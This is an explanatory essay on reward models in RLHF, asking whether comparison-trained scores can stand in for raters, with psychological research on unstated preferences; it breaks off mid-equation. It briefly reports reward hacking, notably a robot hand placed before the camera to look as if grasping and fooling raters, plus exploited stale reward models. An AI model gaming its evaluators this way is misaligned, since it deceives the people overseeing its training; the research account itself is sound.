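# Can a learned reward model replace a human rater who cannot say what they value?

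## How a reward model comes to stand in for a rater

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores outcomes, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movement. The score is meant to match how good a person would find the outcome. The model learns from comparisons, in which that person, the rater, judges which of two outcomes is better. The recorded judgement is called a label. After training, the reward model takes over the rater's work, usually by scoring the outputs of a second AI model, the policy, while that model learns. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

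Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy tries things, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever got a higher reward. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the number. In a video game the score will do, but there is no obvious rule for a robot that helps around the house, an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The people living in the house presumably have something like a value function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good they find it. (Reinforcement learning also uses this term for a different quantity, which isn't meant here.) They mostly can't write this rule down, but they can still say which of two outcomes they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tries to use those comparisons in place of a written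 rule.

### The backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method practical. One experiment trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, to do backflips. A reward function for the Hopper has to be a formula over its sensor readings, and it is hard to see which formula would describe a good backflip. Demonstrating one is also hard, because people would struggle to steer such an unhuman body through a flip. But anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

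A footnote in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a reward function for a backflip that the researchers wrote by hand in two hours. It rewards backward rotation, multiplied by a factor that grows with height and a couple of other readings. The robot trained on it does flip, but the researchers judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. So the formula captured part of what the rater knew about a good flip but left out what made one flip look better than the other.

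The idea of learning from comparisons was not new. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to large neural networks, using a loop of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its simulated world, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
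2. Software picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a rater. The rater chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The database leaves out the "can't tell" answers.
3. The reward model, itself a neural network, adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons so far, and the new scores feed back into the policy's training.

To decide which pairs to ask about, the researchers trained several reward models on different resamplings of the data and chose pairs on which their predictions varied most. (They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking at random.)

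The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. A policy playing the racing game *Enduro* learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, although the game's own score rewards overtaking them.

These three results are the most relevant to a rater who can't state a value function, but they are also the least rigorous, because the authors supplied the comparisons themselves and judged the outcome by watching it. To measure performance, they used tasks that already had a reward function, eight in simulated robotics and seven Atari games, and hid that function from the policy. They then trained on two kinds of labels, choices by human contractors and synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip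 with the higher true reward.

On the robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policy did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the contractors were told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

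The Atari games were harder. On most of them, policies trained with 5,500 human labels did about as well as policies trained with the same number of synthetic labels, or a little worse. On *Enduro*, the policy did better with human labels. A policy exploring at random seldom passes a car, but raters rewarded any progress towards passing one, which gave the policy a reward to learn from. On *Qbert*, the policy never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human-label result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

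The contractors were given written criteria, which appear in Appendix B of the paper. For the Hopper, the priority was that the robot's centre should move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. A rater who follows that instruction is applying a rule that someone else has already put into words. The benchmark results therefore show that a policy can learn a stated rule from a person's comparisons, but they provide little evidence about rules that nobody has stated, for which the 2017 evidence consists of three videos.

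### What happened when the comparisons stopped

Christiano and colleagues also ran a version in which the reward model got all its comparisons at the start of training. This version did poorly. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to a rally that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the policy keeps exploring after the feedback ends, so it reaches situations no rater has compared. The reward model still scores these situations, sometimes too highly, and the policy moves towards the overrated ones because it is trained to maximize its score. If fresh comparisons keep arriving throughout training, a rater can see the endless rally and mark it down.

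Fresh comparisons help only if the rater can see what is wrong. In the same project, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the raters approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. The reward model had arguably worked well, since it had learned what the raters would choose.

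### The pipeline for language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) extended the method to text, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. The process has changed little since. Developers sample two answers to a prompt from a language model and ask a rater which is better. After collecting many thousands of these choices, they fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

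In practice, raters often see more than two answers at once, which saves them from rereading the prompt for each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters could have given each answer a mark out of ten instead, but Ziegler and colleagues found that raters struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Christiano and colleagues had found with clips.

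The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To get from choices to numbers it needs an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it step by step. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

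Here $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that the rater prefers $A$ to $B$, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. A lead of one point gives $A$ a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Only the gap counts: adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. (How much of a value function such gaps can pin down is a mathematical question with a literature of its own.)

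Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. It does this by minimising a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $r_\theta$ for the scores it gives with those parameters. $D$ is the set of comparisons, each made up of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_c$ the rater chose and the answer $y_r$ the rater rejected. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that set, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the chosen answer three points higher than the rejected one, the loss on that comparison is about 0.05. If it scores the chosen answer three points lower, the loss is about 3.05, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

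The formula implies that raters make mistakes when two answers have similar rewards and almost never when the rewards are far apart. Christiano and colleagues rejected this and assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. The unmodified formula is still the textbook version, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents comparison labels and the Bradley–Terry loss as the standard method.

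### Training on the scores, and how far to go

The last step is to train the policy on the reward model's scores, and here developers add a brake. Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the score of an answer that the policy now gives far more often than the starting model did.

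The logarithm in that formula, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. It measures, in nats, how far training has moved the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the text coherent and partly to keep the policy to the kinds of answer for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to limit over-optimisation, which is when the learned score still rises during training but what it stands for gets worse.

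A reward model can also be used without further training of the policy, by drawing N answers to the same prompt and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. This is called best-of-N, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* works through the mathematics. Best-of-N shifts the distribution of outputs too, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N (it is $\log N - (N-1)/N$ when no two answers tie). It is about 0.6 nats for best-of-4 and about 3.2 for best-of-64. In tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Matching that with best-of-N would take about 60,000 answers to every prompt.

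### Why developers do not just ask the rater

No rater will read 60,000 answers to one prompt, and reinforcement learning also needs a great many judgements. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million answers, but had 5,000 human comparisons for the tasks about writing style and 60,000 for summarisation. At the four seconds or so that Christiano's contractors needed to compare two video clips, 2 million judgements would take one person more than 2,200 hours, and text is slower to judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward reduces the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. For an Atari game, they estimated about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, so human time was no longer the obvious bottleneck.

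Ouyang and colleagues needed rankings on 33,000 prompts to train their reward model, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels. More recent work can avoid new raters altogether. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team turned a base language model into an assistant without commissioning any new human annotation. For the RLHF stage, the team downloaded an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and used it to score every answer the policy gave to 75,815 prompts. The prompts came from a public dataset that includes human preference labels, but the team ignored those labels in training. Any human judgement that reached the policy at this stage came through a reward model that another group had built for general use.

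The team had limited trust in the reward model. They ran this stage last, after training on tasks with checkable answers, so that the policy would train for less time on a reward it could exploit. They dropped prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer had followed them. They also note that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

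### Three claims inside one

The argument for using a reward model in place of a rater who can't explain their values conflates three claims, each of which could be false even if the other two are true.

- **(a)** People can recognise better outcomes by standards that they cannot define.
- **(b)** Their comparisons carry enough information to recover those standards.
- **(c)** The recovered score can take the rater's place.

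Claim (a) is about human psychology. It is false if raters often feel that they recognize a better answer when they don't, or if they could state their criteria after two hours of patient effort.

The backflip gives (b) some support, but a comparison records only what the rater chose, which can differ from what the rater values. In Ziegler's summarization experiment, for example, the trained policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. No amount of such data would recover the standard the researchers had in mind. The model also depends on whose choices it is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues state that theirs reflects the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers,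 not human values in some wider sense.

Claim (c) needs splitting again because "take the rater's place" can mean two things. The reward model can predict which of two outcomes the rater would choose, or it can serve as a training target, the score that a policy is trained to maximise. Researchers can test prediction with little effort by holding back some comparisons and counting how many the reward model gets right. A good result on that test can easily make people too confident that the model will also work as a training target.

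A reward model can agree with a rater on almost every random pair of answers and still be unsafe to use in the rater's place. Suppose it ranks answers just as the rater would, except that it mistakenly gives one answer in a thousand an absurdly high score. The fault affects only about one random comparison in 500, so the reward model looks nearly perfect. But in best-of-N sampling with N at 5,000, the chance of drawing at least one faulty answer is over 99%, and the reward model will then select a faulty answer. Training a policy against the reward model also searches for high-scoring answers, though in a less orderly way.

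## Psychological experiments on judging without stated reasons

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge, his term for knowledge that people can't put into words. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Its first example is that people can pick out a face they know from thousands of others but usually can't explain how.

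Police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble a fair likeness of a suspect. Polanyi argued that the witness still has to match each picture against a remembered face and can't say how the matching works. He was answering the objection that witnesses could tell what they knew if given the right means. Someone choosing between two clips of a backflip is in much the same position as the witness, because somebody else supplies the clips and the rater only has to recognise the better one.

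Tacit knowledge can still follow a rule. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi explained that cyclists stay upright by steering into a curve whose sharpness, for a given angle of imbalance, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists roughly follow this rule without knowing it. This is a hopeful case for a reward model because there is a formula to find, even though the person using it couldn't state it.

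But cyclists who make a mistake fall off, whereas a rater who prefers the worse of two chatbot answers usually never finds out. Evidence for claim (a), that people recognise better outcomes by standards they can't define, therefore has to show both that people are bad at stating their standards and that their unexplained choices reflect something worth recovering.

### Wrong reasons for real choices

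Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, assembled the classic evidence that people misreport why they chose something. In their most famous demonstration, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. A version with four different nightgowns and 378 people also showed a bias to the right. (The finding was an accident. The researchers had been trying, without success, to sway people with the smell of the garments.)

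In another demonstration, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. When asked for their reasons, students said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent, and almost never mentioned the word pairs. A third group watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating and said these had made them dislike him. His accent and appearance were the same in both versions, so their dislike of him must have made these traits seem irritating.

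Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe how they reach a choice. When explaining a choice, people pick a plausible cause, as an outsider would, and are sometimes right. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general.

The stocking study has since drawn much criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, note that shoppers tended to examine the stockings one at a time from left to right. A shopper who switches to the next pair whenever it is no worse than the last will choose the right-most pair, and "quality" is a fair description of what that shopper was judging. They compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, whom nobody would describe as unconsciously influenced by the day of the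 week. A commentary published alongside Newell and Shanks adds that because the stockings were identical, shoppers had no good reason to find, and any reason they gave had to be wrong. That tells us little about people who do have a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related philosophical objection, that researchers have confused introspection on a decision with knowledge of what caused it. The position effect is also unreliable. According to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, some later studies found that people favour items at the edge of a row, and others found that they avoid them.

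The best recent evidence suggests that people often know how they choose. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with a total of 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each pair differing on nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowers the three averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

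Other participants saw all of someone's choices and tried to infer the weights. They were less accurate than the person who had made the choices, which counts against the idea that people explain themselves just as an outsider would. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people might also draw on memories of earlier choices that the observers never saw, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge.

In these studies, though, the experimenters had already named the nine attributes, and participants only had to weigh them. People rating backflips have no such list, and OpenAI's hand-written formula did not capture a backflip's elegance. The work of Morris and colleagues makes it hard to believe that people are generally ignorant of their own standards, but it does not rule out a narrower version of claim (a), about qualities that have no ready name.

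In some cases, people recognise their own standard better than they can state it. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which family doctors decided whether to prescribe for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts showing how heavily different doctors had weighted those facts, and picked the three they thought were closest to their own approach. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In earlier experiments of this kind, weights fitted to people's past judgements almost always predicted their new judgements better than their stated weights did.

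### When people have to give reasons first

Polanyi thought that attending to the details of a skill can spoil it, as when a pianist starts watching their own fingers. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested a similar idea with 49 students. The students tasted five strawberry jams that expert tasters had ranked from good to bad. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Everyone then rated the jams. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who had given reasons.

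The 0.55 correlation is at least as interesting as the drop, because it means that students with no training and no stated criteria put the jams in something like the trained tasters' order, as we would expect if claim (a) were true. Wilson and Schooler explain the drop by proposing that people who have to give reasons settle on criteria that are easy to name, such as chunkiness, and then rate by those. In a second study, of 243 students choosing courses, they found a similar fall in agreement with experts, both when students analysed their reasons and when they evaluated every attribute of every course.

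Memory may account for some of this, because most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five people are too few to show much.

Expert opinion is also an odd standard for taste, since a student who likes runny jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead used the chooser's own later opinion. Students who analysed their reasons before picking a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't. The researchers expect analysing reasons to shift people's attitudes most when they know little about the thing they are judging, or when a misleading reason comes easily to mind.

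The jam study was small, and the best replication evidence concerns a related effect called verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. In the original 1990 experiment, according to *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who had described a bank robber from a video were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up. When Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment, the gap was 4% if people gave the description immediately and 16% if they gave it after a 20-minute delay. The effect seems to be real, though smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing.

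The evidence is much weaker for a bolder claim, that people make better complex decisions when distracted from thinking about them. In one early study, 60% of distracted participants picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they had thought about it. Putting reasons into words can apparently damage some judgements of taste and appearance, but that doesn't mean unexamined judgements are better in general.

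### Why comparing may be easier than scoring

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to get numbers from people who only make comparisons. In this theory, the law of comparative judgement, looking at an item produces a momentary impression of its quality. The impression varies from one occasion to the next around an average for that item, and a person picks whichever of two items makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version, known as Case V, the impressions vary independently, by the same amount, and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Then

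$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average impressions, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single impression, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If two essays are one $\sigma$ apart, the better one wins 76% of the time. At two $\sigma$ it wins 92% of the time. The upsets are useful, because their frequency shows how far apart the essays are.

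The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve in Thurstone's model with a logistic one. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat both models as members of one family, in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference in their quality. Thurstone also applied his method to the seriousness of crimes, asking 266 students to compare 19 offences in pairs. Seriousness, as is usually the case with values, has no physical measurement to check the answers against.

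A rater who compares two items doesn't have to remember what a "7" means. Comparing also removes errors that shift both scores equally. If a rater in a generous mood adds ten marks to everything, today's scores won't be comparable with yesterday's, but today's comparisons won't change because both items get the extra ten.

A score out of 100 carries far more information than a choice between two options, and anyone can turn scores into comparisons by sorting them. If people compared things by silently scoring each one, asking for comparisons directly should give no better answers than asking for scores and sorting them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to either score or compare,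 then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
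| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring on every task, so people evidently don't compare items by scoring each one first. Some of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers, since the comparing version paired up the same questions. But the big improvements were on questions of fact, such as distances. The differences were only two percentage points for taglines and five for search results, the tasks closest to judgements of value. Those two tasks have no right answers, so "error" in their rows means disagreement between workers.

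Lower noise per judgement doesn't guarantee better final estimates, because each comparison carries so little information. Suppose researchers collect $n$ judgements about $d$ items. Let $\sigma_s$ be the noise in a score and $\sigma_c$ the noise in a comparison, both on the scale of the items' quality. With the best method of estimation, and in the worst case, the average squared error per item is

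$$\text{scoring: } \frac{d\,\sigma_s^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparing: } C\,\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

Here $C$ depends on how widely the items' qualities are spread relative to the noise. As $n$ grows, both errors shrink in the same way, so collecting more data doesn't change which format is better. Comparing gives the smaller error when $C\sigma_c^2$ is smaller than $\sigma_s^2$.

Shah and colleagues could only bound $C$ loosely. Even their tightest bounds allow any value from 0.0002 to 80. Comparing is then certain to do better than scoring only if its noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scoring, and certain to do worse only if its noise is about 70 times greater. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. This works for distances between cities, but not for a rater's values, which have no known answers to check against.

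They also pooled the judgements of five workers in each format, for the three tasks where the data allowed it. Comparing roughly halved the squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330 for scoring) and was somewhat more accurate for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the noise in the two formats was similar, scoring had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparing gave a more accurate rank order on all three tasks.

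### Marking school work by comparison

Schools have tried Thurstone's method on a large scale. Teachers look at two essays at a time and say which is better, rather than marking each against a list of criteria, and software turns their choices into a scale. *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.96 for children's writing, far higher than ordinary essay marking usually achieves. A reliability of 1 would mean that the differences between the estimated scores contain no error.

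The trouble is in how researchers calculate that figure. The usual formula is

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the scores}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

If the estimated scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.4, the reliability is 0.90. Anything that artificially spreads out the scores inflates this figure. Pollitt's adaptive software used early results to pair essays that seemed close in quality. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other winners, so its score has little chance to fall through a loss to a mediocre essay. Bramley (2015), in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated this process and obtained substantial reliabilities even from judges who chose at random.

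Random pairing avoids that problem. A more direct check is to split the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices and see how well the scales agree. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement*, looked at 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. At 30 comparisons each, 1,000 essays would need 15,000 judgements, since every judgement covers two essays.

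So teachers can agree on which essay is better without a marking scheme. But the resulting scale combines the group's judgments and need not match any single teacher's. It could also be reliable for a bad reason, such as all the teachers being swayed by length or neat handwriting.

### Choices that don't fit a value function

Thurstone's theory takes for granted that each item has an average value in the rater's mind. Some experiments suggest that it may not.

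If a person's choices follow a single value function, and they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes an attempt to make people break this rule. Tversky offered five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The shaded part of a wheel showed the chance, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. People tended to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when they compared the first and last, where the difference in odds was plain. Their preferences therefore formed a cycle, which cannot be reproduced by giving each gamble a single score.

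Six of the eight participants showed this pattern over repeated trials, but Tversky had chosen those eight from a group of 18 because they leaned that way in a first session. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) found that nearly all the data it examined, old and new, were consistent with preferences that change from moment to moment but are transitive at any given moment. It seems that researchers can provoke circular preferences, but not easily.

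Preference reversals are much more robust. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described them in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

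Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. Their choice and their prices rank the two bets in opposite orders. If they acted on both, a trader could sell them the long shot for $5.90, swap it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and buy the safe bet back for $3.60. They would end up with no bet and $2.30 less than they started with.

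Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 173 people, and 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The researchers later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away by testing a list of alternative explanations with real money at stake, but they found it again.

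*The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) traced only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences. Most came from people overpricing the long shot, probably because stating a price in money draws attention to the size of the prize. Because so few reversals involve intransitive preferences, they are easy to miss in a reward model's training data. If raters only compare options, their choices may be consistent with one another, and the reward model will learn a value function that fits those choices but differs from the one their prices would have produced.

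Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concludes more generally that people often have no stored value to report and work one out when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. An experiment on faces seems to support this. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, describes how Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two women's faces was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People failed to notice 308 of 354 swaps (87%). They may not have been looking for a trick, but it seems unlikely that they had a firm preference between the two faces.

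Irrelevant numbers can also affect the prices people say they would pay. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Later researchers, including Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), found that irrelevant numbers had much weaker effects on prices. If the original result holds even in part, it favours asking people to compare similar goods rather than price them, since the digits changed the prices but not the order.

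### Which judgements are stable enough to model

Plott (1996) replied to this literature by arguing that people discover their preferences through practice. In his view, early choices are erratic but become more consistent with experience and feedback. Cox and Grether (1996) found some support for this in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, where reversals became less common after people had priced the bets repeatedly in a market. Raters seldom get that kind of feedback, because they may judge thousands of answers without experiencing the consequences of their choices.

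A reward model needs raters who usually favour the same option when a question is repeated or asked differently. They don't have to be perfectly consistent, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes. Raters are most likely to meet this standard when the judgement concerns a fact, such as which city is further away or whether a robot moved forward. It also seems likely for experienced judges with a shared background, such as teachers marking essays, and for familiar goods like homes, where a few attributes decide most choices.

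The risk is greater when options are unfamiliar, nearly equal, or each better in a different way. Tversky's gambles and the long shot were designed to have that last property, and many pairs of chatbot answers happen to have it too. If one answer is more thorough and the other is clearer, a rater's choice may depend on which quality the instructions bring to mind. A backflip is probably easier to judge. Most people have never seen a one-legged robot do one, but they have watched bodies move all their lives and can see a clumsy landing at a glance.

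## Statistical models of expert judges

A rater with stable standards can still apply them unevenly, because people get tired, bored and distracted. A model fitted to that rater's past judgements has no off days, so it might follow the rater's standards better than the rater does. Psychologists tested this idea decades before anyone trained a reward model. They called the method judgemental bootstrapping, because the experts seemed to be pulling themselves up by their own bootstraps. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.)

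The method needs an expert who has judged many cases using the same kinds of facts, known as cues. For a loan, the cues might be the applicant's income, savings and debts. A regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that best matches the expert's judgements, and this sum then replaces the expert's judgement on new cases. The regression does not use the outcomes of the cases.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

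*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reported the classic test, using judgements that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had to distinguish psychotic patients, who had lost contact with reality, from neurotic ones, who were disturbed but had not. For each of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, the psychologists saw only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The patients' existing clear diagnoses, 47% of them psychotic, served as the right answers.

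Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of MMPI scores to each clinician's ratings. The sum looked like a poor substitute for the clinician because, according to MMPI lore, the two kinds of patient differed in the pattern of their scores, which a weighted sum would miss. Goldberg then measured validity, the correlation between a set of ratings and the diagnoses.

| | Clinicians | Models of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
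| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they copied, and the other four were behind by at most 0.01. The gains were small, and both clinicians and models had low accuracy. Even the best possible weighted sum, fitted to the actual diagnoses, reached only 0.46.

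Goldberg had fitted the models to ratings of the same patients he tested them on, which might have given them an unfair advantage. When he fitted them to ratings of about 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, the model was still more accurate than the judge 79% of the time. When he used only 86 patients to fit them, the figure was 72%.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to reward models, which usually learn from many raters. Averaging 29 opinions of each patient had already cancelled most of the clinicians' random errors. This left little error for a model of the average to remove, and the model did slightly worse than the average itself. The average also beat the typical clinician's model. Goldberg suggested that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling them, although pooling takes more work because every judge has to see every case.

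### Why a copy can beat the original

The usual explanation relies on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed as a picture of judgement: people see the world through cues, as if through a lens. Its equation breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes.
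- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcomes: their correlation with the weighted sum of cues that fits them best.
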